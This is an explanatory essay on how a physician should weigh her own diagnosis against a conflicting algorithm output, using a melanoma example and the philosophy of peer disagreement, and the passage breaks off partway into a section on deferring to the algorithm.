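# When a human expert and an algorithm disagree: suspending judgement, deferring, or examining the reasons

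## What it means for an expert and an algorithm to disagree

A human expert and an algorithm disagree when they assess the same case and reach answers that cannot both be right, or recommendations that cannot both be followed. These disagreements arise where institutions use statistical software alongside trained professionals, for example when a radiologist reads a chest X-ray or a judge decides on bail with a risk score in the file. Most of the writing on them concerns medicine. This literature draws on the philosophy of disagreement between people and the psychology of how people rely on machines. The practical question is what the decision-maker should believe, and then do, given both answers.

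In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a dermatologist examines a dark mole on a patient's shoulder through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that shows structures beneath the surface of the skin. She judges the mole benign and would put her chance of being right at 90 per cent. The clinic's software then processes a photograph from the same instrument and returns a score of 0.9 for melanoma, the cancer that causes most skin cancer deaths. Neither has made an obvious mistake. The photograph is sharp, the dermatologist is experienced, independent researchers have tested the software on similar patients, and nothing in the patient's history or on the rest of the skin favours either conclusion. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, call this a "faultless conflict" and observe that it is becoming less and less clear what a physician should do in such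 a case.

Such disagreements will persist even as software improves. If the classifier's answers always matched the dermatologist's, it could never correct her, so a system that outperforms physicians must sometimes contradict them. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* and add that physicians do not know how to use information that conflicts with their existing beliefs.

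How often experts and algorithms disagree depends on the task. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, a 2023 analysis of a chest X-ray aid in routine use, reported an average disagreement rate of 6.5 per cent. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a 2026 study of nail disorders, compared which cases each rater got right, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.51 among dermatologists, 0.63 among algorithms and −0.08 between the two groups. The last figure is very uncertain (−0.58 to 0.43), so it is only weak evidence that agreement is lower between the groups than within them, and it doesn't establish how much lower.

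### How the classifier arrives at its score

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Developers build one for melanoma from labelled examples rather than written rules. They collect thousands of photographs, each with a label such as "melanoma" or "benign" that comes from a biopsy (a laboratory examination of the tissue) or from the opinion of other dermatologists. They run the photographs through a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetical operations with adjustable settings called weights. After each batch, a procedure called backpropagation adjusts each weight slightly to bring the outputs closer to the labels, and after many rounds the outputs mostly match them.

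*What is AI?* (Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020), a guide for dermatologists, describes the usual short cut, in which developers take a network already trained on other pictures and train it further on pictures of skin. Developers trained a landmark 2017 system this way on 127,463 images.

The developers hold some photographs back for testing, to find out whether the network has picked up something general about moles or has merely fitted the examples it was given. Pictures from a different source make for a harder test. Du‐Harpur and colleagues recount how one network had done very well in its makers' own evaluation and then gave the correct diagnosis for only 29 of 100 lesions when other researchers tried it on an unfamiliar collection. To call the classifier in the mole case "validated" means that it has passed the harder kind of test. (Facts of this sort, about how a system was built,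 tested and used, go by the name of reliability indicators.)

For a new photograph the network returns a number between 0 and 1. That is not yet an answer, because someone has to choose the threshold above which the software reports "melanoma". A lower threshold catches more cancers and flags more harmless moles. Suppose that, with the threshold at 0.5, the classifier processes 100 suspicious moles, and biopsies later show that 20 of them were melanomas:

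| | Melanoma on biopsy | Benign on biopsy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output "melanoma" | 18 | 16 |
| Output "benign" | 2 | 64 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier identifies, here 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of benign moles that it correctly labels benign, here 64 of 80, or 80 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 82 of 100. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a program that answered "benign" for every mole would be right 80 times out of 100 but miss every melanoma.

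These figures don't show whether a score of 0.9 means that melanoma is 90 per cent likely. That depends on calibration, which is how closely a judge's confidence (the probability it gives to its own answer) matches the share of its answers that prove right. Suppose ten of the hundred moles scored close to 0.9. If nine were melanomas, the classifier is well calibrated at that level. If only six were, it is overconfident there, and the dermatologist should read its 0.9 as about 0.6. A classifier can separate moles well and still be badly calibrated. If every score and the threshold were halved, the table above would not change, but a mole that had scored 0.9 would now score 0.45. Deep networks are often overconfident, and people's stated confidence may not match their record either.

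### Confidence in an answer, trust in its source

The same hundred moles give three figures that could each be taken as a measure of how far she should trust the classifier. It was right in 82 per cent of all cases. It was right in 18 of the 34 cases it labelled "melanoma" (53 per cent) and, on the more favourable supposition, in nine of the ten cases it scored near 0.9. For the mole on the shoulder, the last figure is the most useful because it uses the most information about this particular output, but it also rests on the fewest cases.

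Trust in a source is a judgement about its answers over many cases, so the dermatologist can trust the classifier and still have little confidence in its output on one blurred photograph. Confidence in an answer also depends on how common melanoma is among the moles being examined. In a screening programme with 20 melanomas among 1,000 moles, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 18 true alarms and 196 false ones, so only about one flagged mole in twelve would be cancer.

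The dermatologist and the classifier can each be well calibrated over all their cases and still disagree about this mole, with the dermatologist putting the chance of melanoma at 10 per cent and the classifier at 90. At most one of these figures can match the actual rate of melanoma among the moles on which they disagree in this way. Their separate records do not show which figure is closer, so someone would have to follow up the disputed moles to find out.

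*Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra's Oxford thesis, applies philosophers' distinction between first-order and higher-order evidence to clinical software. The look of a mole is first-order evidence, which bears directly on the diagnosis. A contrary opinion may be higher-order evidence, which bears on how reliably the dermatologist has assessed the first-order evidence. It is disputed whether such an opinion really is higher-order evidence and, if so, how strong it is.

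### Indicators, reasons and opacity

An indicator is a feature of the case that a judge uses as a sign of the answer. For example, a mole's irregular border is an indicator of melanoma, since melanomas tend to grow unevenly. A reason is the indicator together with whatever makes it support the answer in this case. If another doctor shaved off part of the mole last year, it can grow back with an irregular border even though no cancer is present. The indicator is still there, but it is no longer much of a reason to suspect melanoma. A dermatologist can usually explain to a colleague why the border suggests melanoma, and the colleague can then point out the scar.

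For the classifier, even the indicators are hard to obtain. Companies may keep their software secret, and few physicians have the training to read it, but a deeper obstacle would remain even if both problems were solved. A colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels enters the network as 270,000 numbers, which pass through many layers of arithmetic to produce a single score. Anyone with the file can look up any weight, but Mishra argues that these models have far more variables than a human mind can follow at once, and notes that the same abundance makes them powerful. In principle a network could learn to detect the blue-grey veil, a hazy patch that dermatologists look for in melanoma, but Du‐Harpur and colleagues think that in practice the network's features probably differ from the classic diagnostic criteria. Systems of this kind are called opaque, or "black boxes". They can still be reliable,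 and a researcher can fill in the table above for a system that nobody understands.

### Whether a system without beliefs can disagree

People who disagree hold conflicting beliefs, but an algorithm that classifies skin moles probably has no beliefs. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) concede in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that the word "disagreement" may make the software sound too human. They still use it when a system's output differs from the clinician's preferred course of action, without implying that the system is a full agent.

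An algorithm and a dermatologist disagree about a mole when the algorithm's output, read as an answer to the question "is this a melanoma?", is incompatible with the dermatologist's answer to the same question. The algorithm doesn't need to have an opinion for this to happen, just as a thermometer reading of 39 degrees can conflict with a nurse's opinion that a child has no fever. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term "peer model" for an arrangement in which a clinician and an algorithm address the same clinical task and someone then has to balance their solutions.

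The algorithm's lack of beliefs matters more when we apply philosophers' rules for disagreement to it. Much of that literature concerns epistemic peers (roughly, people who are equally likely to be right on the question), and it is about people who can be biased, hear each other out and change their minds. The classifier will return 0.9 for the same photograph however well the dermatologist argues. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that standards such as intelligence and freedom from bias apply to software at all. Software can still be judged by its track record, so Mishra compares physician and model by accuracy rather than by how rationally each handles the evidence.

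Physicians usually know things about the patient that the software is not given. Mishra suggests that the physician first compare the model's output with the opinion she formed from the shared information alone, and then take the rest into account. In the mole case, the physician has no additional information to consider.

### What to believe and what to do

A dermatologist can remove a mole without diagnosing it as malignant. Du‐Harpur and colleagues raise this objection to the 2017 study, which asked dermatologists whether they would biopsy a lesion or reassure the patient and then counted their answers as diagnoses. The decision to biopsy reflects the risk and whether one is willing to accept it.

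Let *p* be the probability of melanoma, *M* the harm of leaving a melanoma in place and *U* the harm of an unnecessary removal. Removal is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *U*, that is, when *p* is greater than *U* / (*U* + *M*). If a missed melanoma is four times as bad as an unnecessary removal, the cut-off is 20 per cent, and the dermatologist, who puts the probability at 10 per cent, should leave the mole alone. If it is nineteen times as bad, the cut-off is 5 per cent, and she should remove the mole even though she still believes it is benign. She and the classifier would then agree on removal despite disagreeing about the diagnosis.

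No score includes the values of *M* and *U*. In *Redefining intelligence*, a 2025 field study, a researcher sits beside a Dutch dermatologist whose software shows a risk percentage next to each mole. The researcher asks him at what percentage it becomes better to operate, and the answer depends on harms as much as on the moles.

An expert and an algorithm can also agree on the facts but disagree about what to do. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical treatment recommender advises a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician wants no drug and close monitoring. They differ over which danger to guard against, and the patient, who has had bad experiences with these drugs, has a view too. Often the physician and the software disagree about both the diagnosis and the treatment, as when a physician suspects stomach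 trouble and plans an outpatient visit while the system flags a probable cardiac event and advises admission. Pozzi and Jongsma use that example in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* to argue that medical decisions are rarely about facts alone.

Hospitals will want a procedure for such disagreements, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 law article, discusses several: letting an algorithm adjudicate, bringing in a second physician, or deciding together with the patient. Each procedure settles who acts and how, but not what the dermatologist should think about the mole in the meantime.

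### Three responses

The dermatologist can suspend judgement, neither believing nor disbelieving that the mole is benign. She can defer to the algorithm and believe that the mole is a melanoma because an algorithm with that record classified it as one. Or she can override the output and continue to believe that the mole is benign.

Suspending judgement differs from putting off a decision, since the dermatologist could be undecided about the mole and still remove it this afternoon. Pozzi and colleagues complain that all-or-nothing choices hide the positions in between. Their physician, for example, might settle on a short course of blood thinners. A mole is either a melanoma or not, which leaves less room for compromise over the diagnosis, but the dermatologist's confidence could still drop from 90 per cent to 60.

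Which response looks sensible depends first on whether she sees the classifier as an expert, a peer or a less expert colleague. The clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* in 2025 disagreed about this, and the study points out that anyone who calls such software the expert will find it hard to justify ignoring its output. People who agree on the classifier's standing still disagree about how far one contrary answer should lower her trust in herself, in the classifier or in both. They also disagree about whether it would help to learn which features of the mole each side relied on, and whether anyone can know the classifier's reasons rather than just its record. The case for keeping her own judgement also depends on whether experts can tell when they are right and the software is wrong, which experiments can test.

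## Suspending judgement and asking another expert

Philosophers who recommend suspending judgement usually begin with disagreements between people, such as jurors, weather forecasters or friends at dinner. They ask what you should believe when an epistemic peer, someone who had seemed as likely as you to be right, disagrees with you. If the argument carries over to software, a dermatologist should stop believing that a mole is benign when a classifier she considers as reliable as herself labels it malignant.

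### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines that you and four friends have agreed to add a 20 per cent tip to a dinner bill and split the total evenly. You and one of the friends each work out the shares in your heads. You get $43 and she gets $45. The two of you have done this many times and nearly always agreed, and when you disagreed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is especially tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and each of you feels as sure as usual. Christensen thinks you should become less confident of $43 and more confident of $45, and should probably end up about equally confident of each.

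Christensen makes his main argument about two equally good weather forecasters, but it also applies to the bill. Suppose someone had asked you before dinner which of you would be wrong if your answers differed. You would have said it could just as easily be you as her. Now that your answers do differ, your calculation looks right to you, but you knew beforehand that it would, and hers looks right to her too. He compares this to two watches of the same make and age, both reliable so far, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. At least one of them is wrong, and wearing one doesn't help you tell which.

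Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls the general position the equal weight view. In the formulation quoted by the philosopher Wilson, when you learn that an adviser disagrees, the probability you assign to being right should equal the one you would have assigned before thinking the question through, conditional on what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. You can take into account that your friend has finished a bottle of wine on her own, but not how convincing your own sum looks.

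Elga argues that denying the view has an absurd consequence. If you could favour your own answer in each dispute, you could come to think yourself better than your adviser just by noting the disagreements and assuming that she made most of the mistakes. A dermatologist who treated the classifier this way would count every disagreement as the classifier's error. After fifty disagreements, she would seem to have strong evidence that she was better than the classifier, even though she had not seen a single biopsy result.

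Richard Feldman, another defender of the equal weight view, thinks that two equally careful people who have reviewed the same information and reached contrary conclusions should both suspend judgement. Kelly, who quotes him in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* but rejects the view, observes that it needs degrees of confidence. An atheist and an agnostic can't meet halfway if the only options are belief, disbelief and suspension, but if the atheist gives the existence of God a probability of 0.1 and the agnostic 0.5, they can meet at 0.3.

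The dermatologist's probability that the mole is melanoma is 10 per cent and the classifier's is 90 per cent. Giving the two equal weight gives an average of 50 per cent, so she should suspend judgement. If the classifier's probability had been 50 per cent, the average would have been 30 per cent, and she would still have leaned towards benign. Equal weighting therefore leads to suspension only when the dermatologist and the classifier are about equally confident of opposite answers.

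She can still act while undecided about the mole. If her cut-off for removal is 20 per cent, she should take the mole off, and the biopsy will show who was right. Many medical disagreements can't be settled this way. When the physician and the treatment recommender disagree about blood thinners, giving the drug won't show who was right, because a good recovery wouldn't prove that the patient had needed it.

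### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Your friend's answer of $45 is some evidence that she has made a mistake, but it is also evidence that you have. Christensen makes this point in response to the objection that the disagreement itself shows the other person is unreliable, at least this time. He finds roughly this thought in the philosopher Richard Foley, who holds that when someone you know little about contradicts you, she has become unreliable from your point of view. If you say "it's $43, she got $45, so she's wrong", you are using the disputed sum to discredit the person who disputes it.

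Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, turns this into a principle he calls Independence. When you assess the credentials of someone's opinion to decide whether to change your own, you should do so "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind" your initial belief. He thinks this principle marks the main division in the debate. Philosophers who accept it tend to favour large revisions in response to disagreement, while those who reject it leave more room for keeping the initial belief.

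Independence doesn't require you to take every answer seriously. Suppose your friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks you can dismiss this answer, even though your reason ("it can't be more than the whole bill") looks like part of the disputed reasoning. He explains that checking an answer against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that your friend almost certainly hasn't done it. You are relying on the reliability of your method rather than on the calculation itself.

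High confidence alone doesn't justify keeping your view when someone disagrees. In another of his examples, each of a million lottery tickets carries three six-digit numbers, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket and the sum doesn't match the winning number, so you are almost certain that she has lost. Then she adds them up and says that she has won. If you can rule out a joke, your confidence should fall sharply, because the disagreement is now about addition and she adds as well as you do.

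Under Independence, the dermatologist may consider how sharp the photograph is, how the software performed on similar patients, how good her own record is and whether she is at the end of a twelve-hour shift. If the photograph turned out to show a shirt button, she could dismiss the score as easily as the $450. But she may not reason that because the border is smooth and the colour even, the software must be wrong. This restriction is demanding, since her training consists largely of learning to read borders and colours, and people who think she should keep her own judgement will object to it.

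Other philosophers resist revision because they think the same evidence can make more than one answer reasonable. Christensen tests this idea on two doctors who have examined the same patient and read the same literature. Only two theories explain the symptoms. Theory A is simpler, but theory B fits the data slightly better. One doctor cares more about simplicity and gives A a probability of 65 per cent, while his colleague gives it 35 per cent. The treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order it while conceding that her figure is as well supported as his. In Christensen's view, he should either find fault with how she weighs simplicity against fit or move towards her figure.

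Kelly doubts that evidence always supports only one reasonable level of confidence, and argues that the equal weight view depends on this strong assumption. If 0.7 and a slightly lower figure are both perfectly reasonable, and both people have known this all along, it is hard to see why either would have to change their confidence. This is a good argument for small differences, but it helps less with the mole, since 10 per cent and 90 per cent can hardly both be reasonable readings of the same photograph.

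### Kelly's reply: the original evidence still counts

Kelly's main objection applies even if there is only one reasonable answer. He imagines two peers who study the same substantial body of evidence about a hypothesis, where the reasonable level of confidence is 0.2. One peer judges the evidence correctly and settles on 0.2. The other badly overestimates how strongly it supports the hypothesis and settles on 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5 when they learn of each other's conclusions.

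He agrees that the second peer, who should have been at 0.2 from the start, should move, and that the first should probably become somewhat more confident in the hypothesis. But he finds it implausible that they should move equally far. After the meeting they have three pieces of evidence: the original material, the first peer's response of 0.2, and the second's response of 0.8. If 0.5 is the right answer whatever the original material supports, that material stops counting once both peers have formed opinions about it. Ignoring it would make sense for a clinic manager who had been told both verdicts and had never seen the mole, but not for the dermatologist, who can still look at it.

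Kelly also compares the dispute with a conflict inside one person's head. Someone who notices that two of her beliefs are inconsistent has to give something up, but she doesn't have to drop both. If her evidence supports one of them well and the other badly, she can keep the first. He thinks that two people in disagreement should likewise look at what the evidence supports. He calls his alternative the Total Evidence View. (The total evidence view of deference, a related position, treats an authority's answer as one weighty reason to combine with your own.)

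Christensen replies that the equal weight view covers only how to respond to the disagreement, which is one piece of evidence among others. The peer who moved from 0.8 to 0.5 responded correctly to the disagreement, but his belief is still not fully rational because he misread the other evidence. The peer who began at 0.2 read that evidence correctly and then met misleading evidence, her colleague's mistaken opinion. Christensen doesn't fault her for taking it seriously. With minor qualifications, he accepts her moving to 0.5, whereas Kelly thinks she should stop short of 0.5.

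Kelly is right that the evidence doesn't lose its force just because two people have looked at it, but his reply is harder to use as advice. A dermatologist who has misread a mole will be as likely to think her reading correct as one who has read it correctly. If each moves only a little because she thinks her own reading is better, the one who misread the mole will keep her error. To follow Kelly safely, a dermatologist needs some sign that her reading is the better one besides its seeming so to her, such as a long record of biopsy results for moles of this kind. Christensen would let her use that evidence too.

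Christensen also considers a third person who reads the same evidence, sees that it supports 0.2, and then learns that one peer said 0.2 and the other 0.8. Christensen thinks she should end up below 0.5, because one opinion supports her reading and the other counts against it. The peer who started at 0.2 can't count her own opinion as support in the same way. If you work out a sum, noticing that you got 43 gives you no further evidence that 43 is right, but learning that a reliable friend also got 43 does. By the same reasoning, a colleague's opinion can provide a check on the dermatologist's diagnosis that she can't get by consulting her own opinion again, however carefully.

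### Whether an algorithm can be a peer

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, applied the idea of peer disagreement to clinicians and algorithms. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Grote and Berens discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence, and find it hard to say how much weight she should give the output without knowing more about how the algorithm produced it. They add that deferring would seem reasonable, since the developers probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts, so the dermatologist is in effect disagreeing with a group of colleagues.

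Elga's formulation requires only an estimate, made in advance, of who would be right if the two answers differed, so an adviser need not give reasons. Even in some of the human examples, the advisers cannot give reasons. Christensen imagines two people with savant abilities who can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are extremely accurate but not infallible, and neither can say how they do it. When they disagree about a number, he thinks that each should become less confident, even though each still seems to see the answer. Kelly takes it as obvious that readings of 68 and 72 degrees from two equally reliable thermometers are equally strong evidence. A classifier with a good record fits these examples well. It doesn't have to be exactly as accurate as the dermatologist, because Elga extends the equal weight view to advisers who are better or worse than you, whose answers do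 not count the same as yours.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes two ways of putting its "peer model" into practice. In one of them, the clinic adds the two sets of probabilities together and rescales them so that they sum to 100 per cent. Suppose the dermatologist also considers a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless waxy growth that can look like a melanoma:

| | Dermatologist | Classifier | Combined |
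| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Benign mole | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |

She uses the combined figures to decide what to investigate first, and she can get them without discussing anything with anyone. In the other version, the algorithm's answer serves as a second medical opinion. If it agrees with the clinician's own answer, she goes ahead. If the two conflict, she weighs the considerations for and against each and recommends whichever has the stronger clinical case.

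The same paper gives an example of how an overall record can mislead. A clinician and an algorithm grade the severity of knee pain from X-rays. The example assumes that the clinician grades 70 per cent of Black patients and 90 per cent of white patients correctly, while the algorithm grades 90 per cent of Black patients and 70 per cent of white patients correctly. In a clinic with equal numbers of both, each would be right 80 per cent of the time and they would look like peers, but for every patient one of them is the better judge. By the paper's estimate, averaging their scores would give 80 per cent accuracy for everyone, while giving each judge the patients it grades better would give 90 per cent. The paper rejects this division, which would send Black patients to a machine and white patients to a doctor, as too crude. A dermatologist who wants to know whether the classifier is her peer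 on a dark mole on a pale shoulder should therefore look for its results on similar moles in similar patients.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that a diagnostic system can be a peer. They start with disagreements between two physicians. A patient or physician may ask for a second opinion, or a hospital's procedure may require one for certain cases. They argue that in all these situations the second physician owes the case as much care as the first, and both are qualified experts, so they disagree as equals. The physician in charge can't dismiss her colleague's diagnosis without justification. The two exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they find that they need more tests.

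A physician can't do this with software, because no argument of hers will change the score. She could adjust the settings until the output matched her diagnosis, but then it would no longer be a check on that diagnosis. She is expected to take the output seriously but can neither refute it nor defend it as her own conclusion, so she alone bears the burden of justification. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that some techniques show which features influenced an output, but they doubt that these supply reasons in the required sense. In *The Deception of Certainty*, Funer (2022) considers patients, who mostly can't judge the content of a physician's expertise but can question her about her evidence and the consistency of her reasoning. Funer thinks her advice is legitimate only if they have that opportunity.

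Kempt and Nagel have shown that software can't take part in a discussion, but it doesn't follow that its output is weak evidence. Blood tests can't take part in a discussion either, and physicians often change their minds because of them. Kempt and Nagel reject the suggestion that a conflicting output is simply contrary evidence, like a surprising test result, arguing that physicians treat second opinions as assessments by peers. That is true of second opinions from colleagues, but whether software should have that role is the question in dispute.

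Kempt and Nagel's argument about responsibility is stronger. They say that a physician who adopts the software's diagnosis only because the software is usually right has decided the disagreement in favour of one side without resolving it, and that nobody can then answer for the diagnosis if it proves wrong. They compare a physician who consults a colleague with an excellent record, but the colleague disagrees and dies in an accident before the two can talk. Kempt and Nagel think we wouldn't allow the first physician simply to take over the dead colleague's diagnosis. Perhaps not, but we would also find it strange if she remained as confident as before. The example is a good argument for asking someone else, and it is compatible with the equal weight view's advice to lose confidence in the meantime. On this reading, the two sides mean different things by "peer", since the software can be as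 likely as the physician to be right without being able to answer for what it says.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel propose a rule under which the physician in charge makes her diagnosis first and must consult a colleague if the software then returns a conflicting one. If the software confirms her diagnosis, nobody has to do anything more.

In the mole case, the dermatologist would examine the patient and reach her own diagnosis before running the software. Since the software contradicts her, she would ask a second dermatologist to examine the mole and discuss it with her, but she would still make the final diagnosis. If the software had also classified the mole as benign, she could have sent the patient home. A busy hospital would need far fewer second opinions under this rule than if it always asked two physicians. In the chest X-ray analysis with a disagreement rate of 6.5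 per cent, a second physician would have been needed in about 65 of every 1,000 cases instead of all 1,000.

The rule needs a definition of contradiction. Its wording suggests that any difference between the diagnoses counts, but elsewhere in the paper Kempt and Nagel write of outputs that "deviate too far" from the physician's opinion. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are practically the same evidence, but with a threshold of 0.5 the first would confirm the dermatologist's diagnosis of a benign mole and the second would contradict it. Nor is a score of 0.49 reassuring when removal makes sense at 20 per cent. A clinic could set a separate, lower threshold for calling a colleague. *Enabling Fairness* describes a looser trigger, in which the algorithm lists plausible diagnoses and raises a flag only if the clinician's diagnosis isn't among them. This would interrupt physicians less often but would miss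 more cases in which they chose the less likely of two plausible diagnoses.

Kempt and Nagel acknowledge several drawbacks. Because the software is used only after a physician has made an initial diagnosis, it can't save that physician time. The rule also depends on physicians being available, and Kempt and Nagel would relax it in places without doctors, where getting any diagnosis at all matters more than the worry about responsibility. They are most concerned that physicians will look at the output first and then make the "initial" diagnosis, much as some drivers let a partly automated car do things it isn't certified to do. They answer that professional ethics would have to forbid this, but that is a weak safeguard in a clinic where the score appears on the screen next to the photograph.

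Pozzi and colleagues object that asking another physician takes time. A clot in the lung needs prompt treatment for the treatment to work, and the delay could do more harm than either of the disputed treatments. The objection is much weaker for a mole that a colleague down the corridor could look at in ten minutes. The harm from a delay depends on the illness, and it has to be weighed against what the second opinion is likely to change.

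They also point out that the second physician may give a third answer. In the dispute over blood thinners, a colleague might propose thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves clots. The two physicians can then exchange reasons, but they have three recommendations to choose from instead of two. Even if the colleague sides with the first physician, both still disagree with the software and can't exchange reasons with it. Pozzi and colleagues think the rule relies on the second physician being free of the limits and biases that affected the first, an assumption that is particularly doubtful when the software has a demonstrably good record.

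Kempt and Nagel could reply that they wanted someone to be able to answer for the decision, and that two physicians who have talked it over can do that whether or not the software agrees. But the rule is odd as a way of finding the truth, because the software's output can trigger the review but doesn't count towards its result. If the software is more accurate than either physician on moles of this kind, a second dermatologist who shares the first one's habits may well dismiss a correct warning. She should be told the software's track record, and she ought to give its output weight as evidence even though she can't question it.

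The choice of colleague could matter a lot. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, propose using past assessments to find the expert most likely to disagree with an algorithm's output. They tested two methods on 98 cases in which six physicians had each rated the quality of a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix through a magnifying instrument. All six agreed in only about a third of the cases. One method trains a separate model of each physician and picks the physician whose predicted rating differs most from the algorithm's output. The other estimates how the output would change if each physician's ratings had counted slightly more in training, and picks the physician whose ratings would move it furthest in the opposite direction.

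Among the cases with some disagreement, the separate models found a physician who dissented from the algorithm 64 per cent of the time, and the influence method did so 72 per cent of the time. The test was small, concerned image quality and not diagnosis, and didn't measure whether the chosen physician was right. Still, it shows that "ask another physician" is an incomplete instruction, because when six physicians are split, the outcome can depend on who is on duty. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the same methods could find someone to argue for the algorithm's answer, and a fair review of a disputed mole might need both a physician who disagrees with the algorithm and one who agrees.

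### When both sides agree and are wrong

Under the rule of disagreement, the inquiry ends if the physician and the software agree. Pozzi and colleagues, including Sand and Jongsma, question the assumption, among others, that agreement between clinicians and AI is unproblematic. The danger is false confirmation, in which both give the same wrong answer and seem to confirm each other.

Kelly gives an example of the same problem between people. The evidence supports a confidence of only 0.3 in some hypothesis, but two peers misread it, arriving at 0.7 and 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8. When asked for their evidence, each gives the same weak considerations. Kelly finds it incredible that their meeting could have made 0.8 a reasonable opinion when neither had a good reason for a high figure beforehand. Christensen agrees that their shared opinion is not rational and gives the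 same explanation as before, that they responded properly to each other but badly to the evidence. He also thinks that agreement can rightly raise confidence. If you are 92 per cent confident after allowing for your own mistakes, and a peer independently arrives at 91, you should go above 92, because her answer suggests that you haven't made a mistake this time.

How much an agreement is worth depends on whether the two judges tend to make the same mistakes. Take 1,000 suspicious moles of which 200 are melanomas, and suppose that the dermatologist and the classifier each miss 20 of the 200. If their misses are unrelated, the classifier will miss about one in ten of the melanomas that she misses:

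| | Misses unrelated | Misses identical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melanomas that only one side misses | 36 | 0 |
| Melanomas that both sides miss | 2 | 20 |

If the first dermatologist and the software miss melanomas independently of each other, the rule of disagreement sends 36 melanomas to a second dermatologist and leaves two undetected. If they miss the same melanomas, it sends none and leaves 20 undetected. The clinic would see fewer disagreements in the second situation and could easily conclude that the software was working very well.

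Real misses will fall somewhere in between, depending partly on how developers build the classifier. Grote and Berens mention training on expert opinion as a reason to defer to an algorithm. It is also a reason to give less weight to the algorithm's agreement with dermatologists, since a network trained on their labels will have learned some of their mistakes. Using labels from biopsies makes such shared errors less likely, although both dermatologists and the algorithm may still struggle with a melanoma that looks harmless. The study of nail disorders weakly suggests that dermatologists and algorithms can make quite different errors, but its figures are very uncertain.

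Agreement between physician and software is least informative when the physician has seen the output before making up her mind. *Enabling Fairness* cites studies in which clinicians relied too heavily on algorithmic advice and followed it when it was wrong. In such cases the clinic's records show two judgements that agree, although only one was made. In Kempt and Nagel's proposal, the physician judges first and the software second. Besides its role in triggering second opinions, this order is therefore needed for agreement to be informative.

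A clinic could guard against false confirmation by sending a random sample of agreed cases to another dermatologist, or by following up the patients it sent home. The sample would have to be large. If the dermatologist and the algorithm miss the same melanomas, there would be 20 among as many as 820 moles that both call benign, so checking 50 of those moles might find only one. The methods of De-Arteaga and colleagues might improve on a random sample by selecting agreed cases in which another physician would probably disagree, but their test was too small to show whether that physician would be right.

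### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening has long had a procedure for conflicting opinions. Kempt and Nagel write that in Germany a mammogram automatically receives a second expert's opinion, because doctors differ a good deal in how they read these images and because mistakes can seriously harm patients. A false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy or even an amputation, and a missed cancer delays treatment. When two readers disagree, screening programmes commonly refer the images to a third reader or a consensus meeting, a step known as arbitration.

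Kempt and Nagel think that software could take over the checking role here, provided that a physician resolves any conflict. *Enabling Fairness* cites a mammography study in which using an algorithm as the second opinion improved overall accuracy and reduced clinicians' workload. Such an improvement depends on the arbitrators as well as the software. Suppose that a radiologist and the software disagree about 600 women's mammograms, 12 of which show cancer. A panel of radiologists reviews all 600 and recalls 90 women for further tests, including nine of the 12 with cancer. The panel has missed three cancers and spared 507 healthy women a recall.

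Whether the software has helped depends on how many of those nine cancers the first radiologist had missed. If the panel nearly always sided with the radiologist, the programme would pay for 600 reviews and gain almost nothing. If the panel recalled everyone the software flagged, it would find more cancers but also raise many more false alarms, and would in effect be deferring to the software. A programme therefore needs to record whether the radiologist or the software raised the alarm in each disputed case and what the panel decided, and then to follow up the women it didn't recall. The three dismissed cancers will mostly come to light only at the next screening round or when a woman finds a lump. The same is true of any cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed, which never reached the panel.

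## Deferring to the algorithm

A screening panel that always sided with the software would be deferring to it, and the dermatologist could do the same with the mole on the shoulder. On the equal weight view, she moves halfway towards the classifier's judgement because she thinks it is as reliable as she is. The case for deference starts from the assumption that the classifier is more reliable, and if its record is clearly better than hers, it is hard to see why she should move only halfway.

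### The track-record argument

Suppose the clinic has followed up 1,000 moles that the dermatologist and the classifier assessed separately. She was right about 800 of them and the classifier about 900. Since a mole is either a melanoma or not, exactly one of them was right about each of the 200 moles on which they disagreed:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dermatologist right | 750 | 50 |
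| Dermatologist wrong | 150 | 50 |

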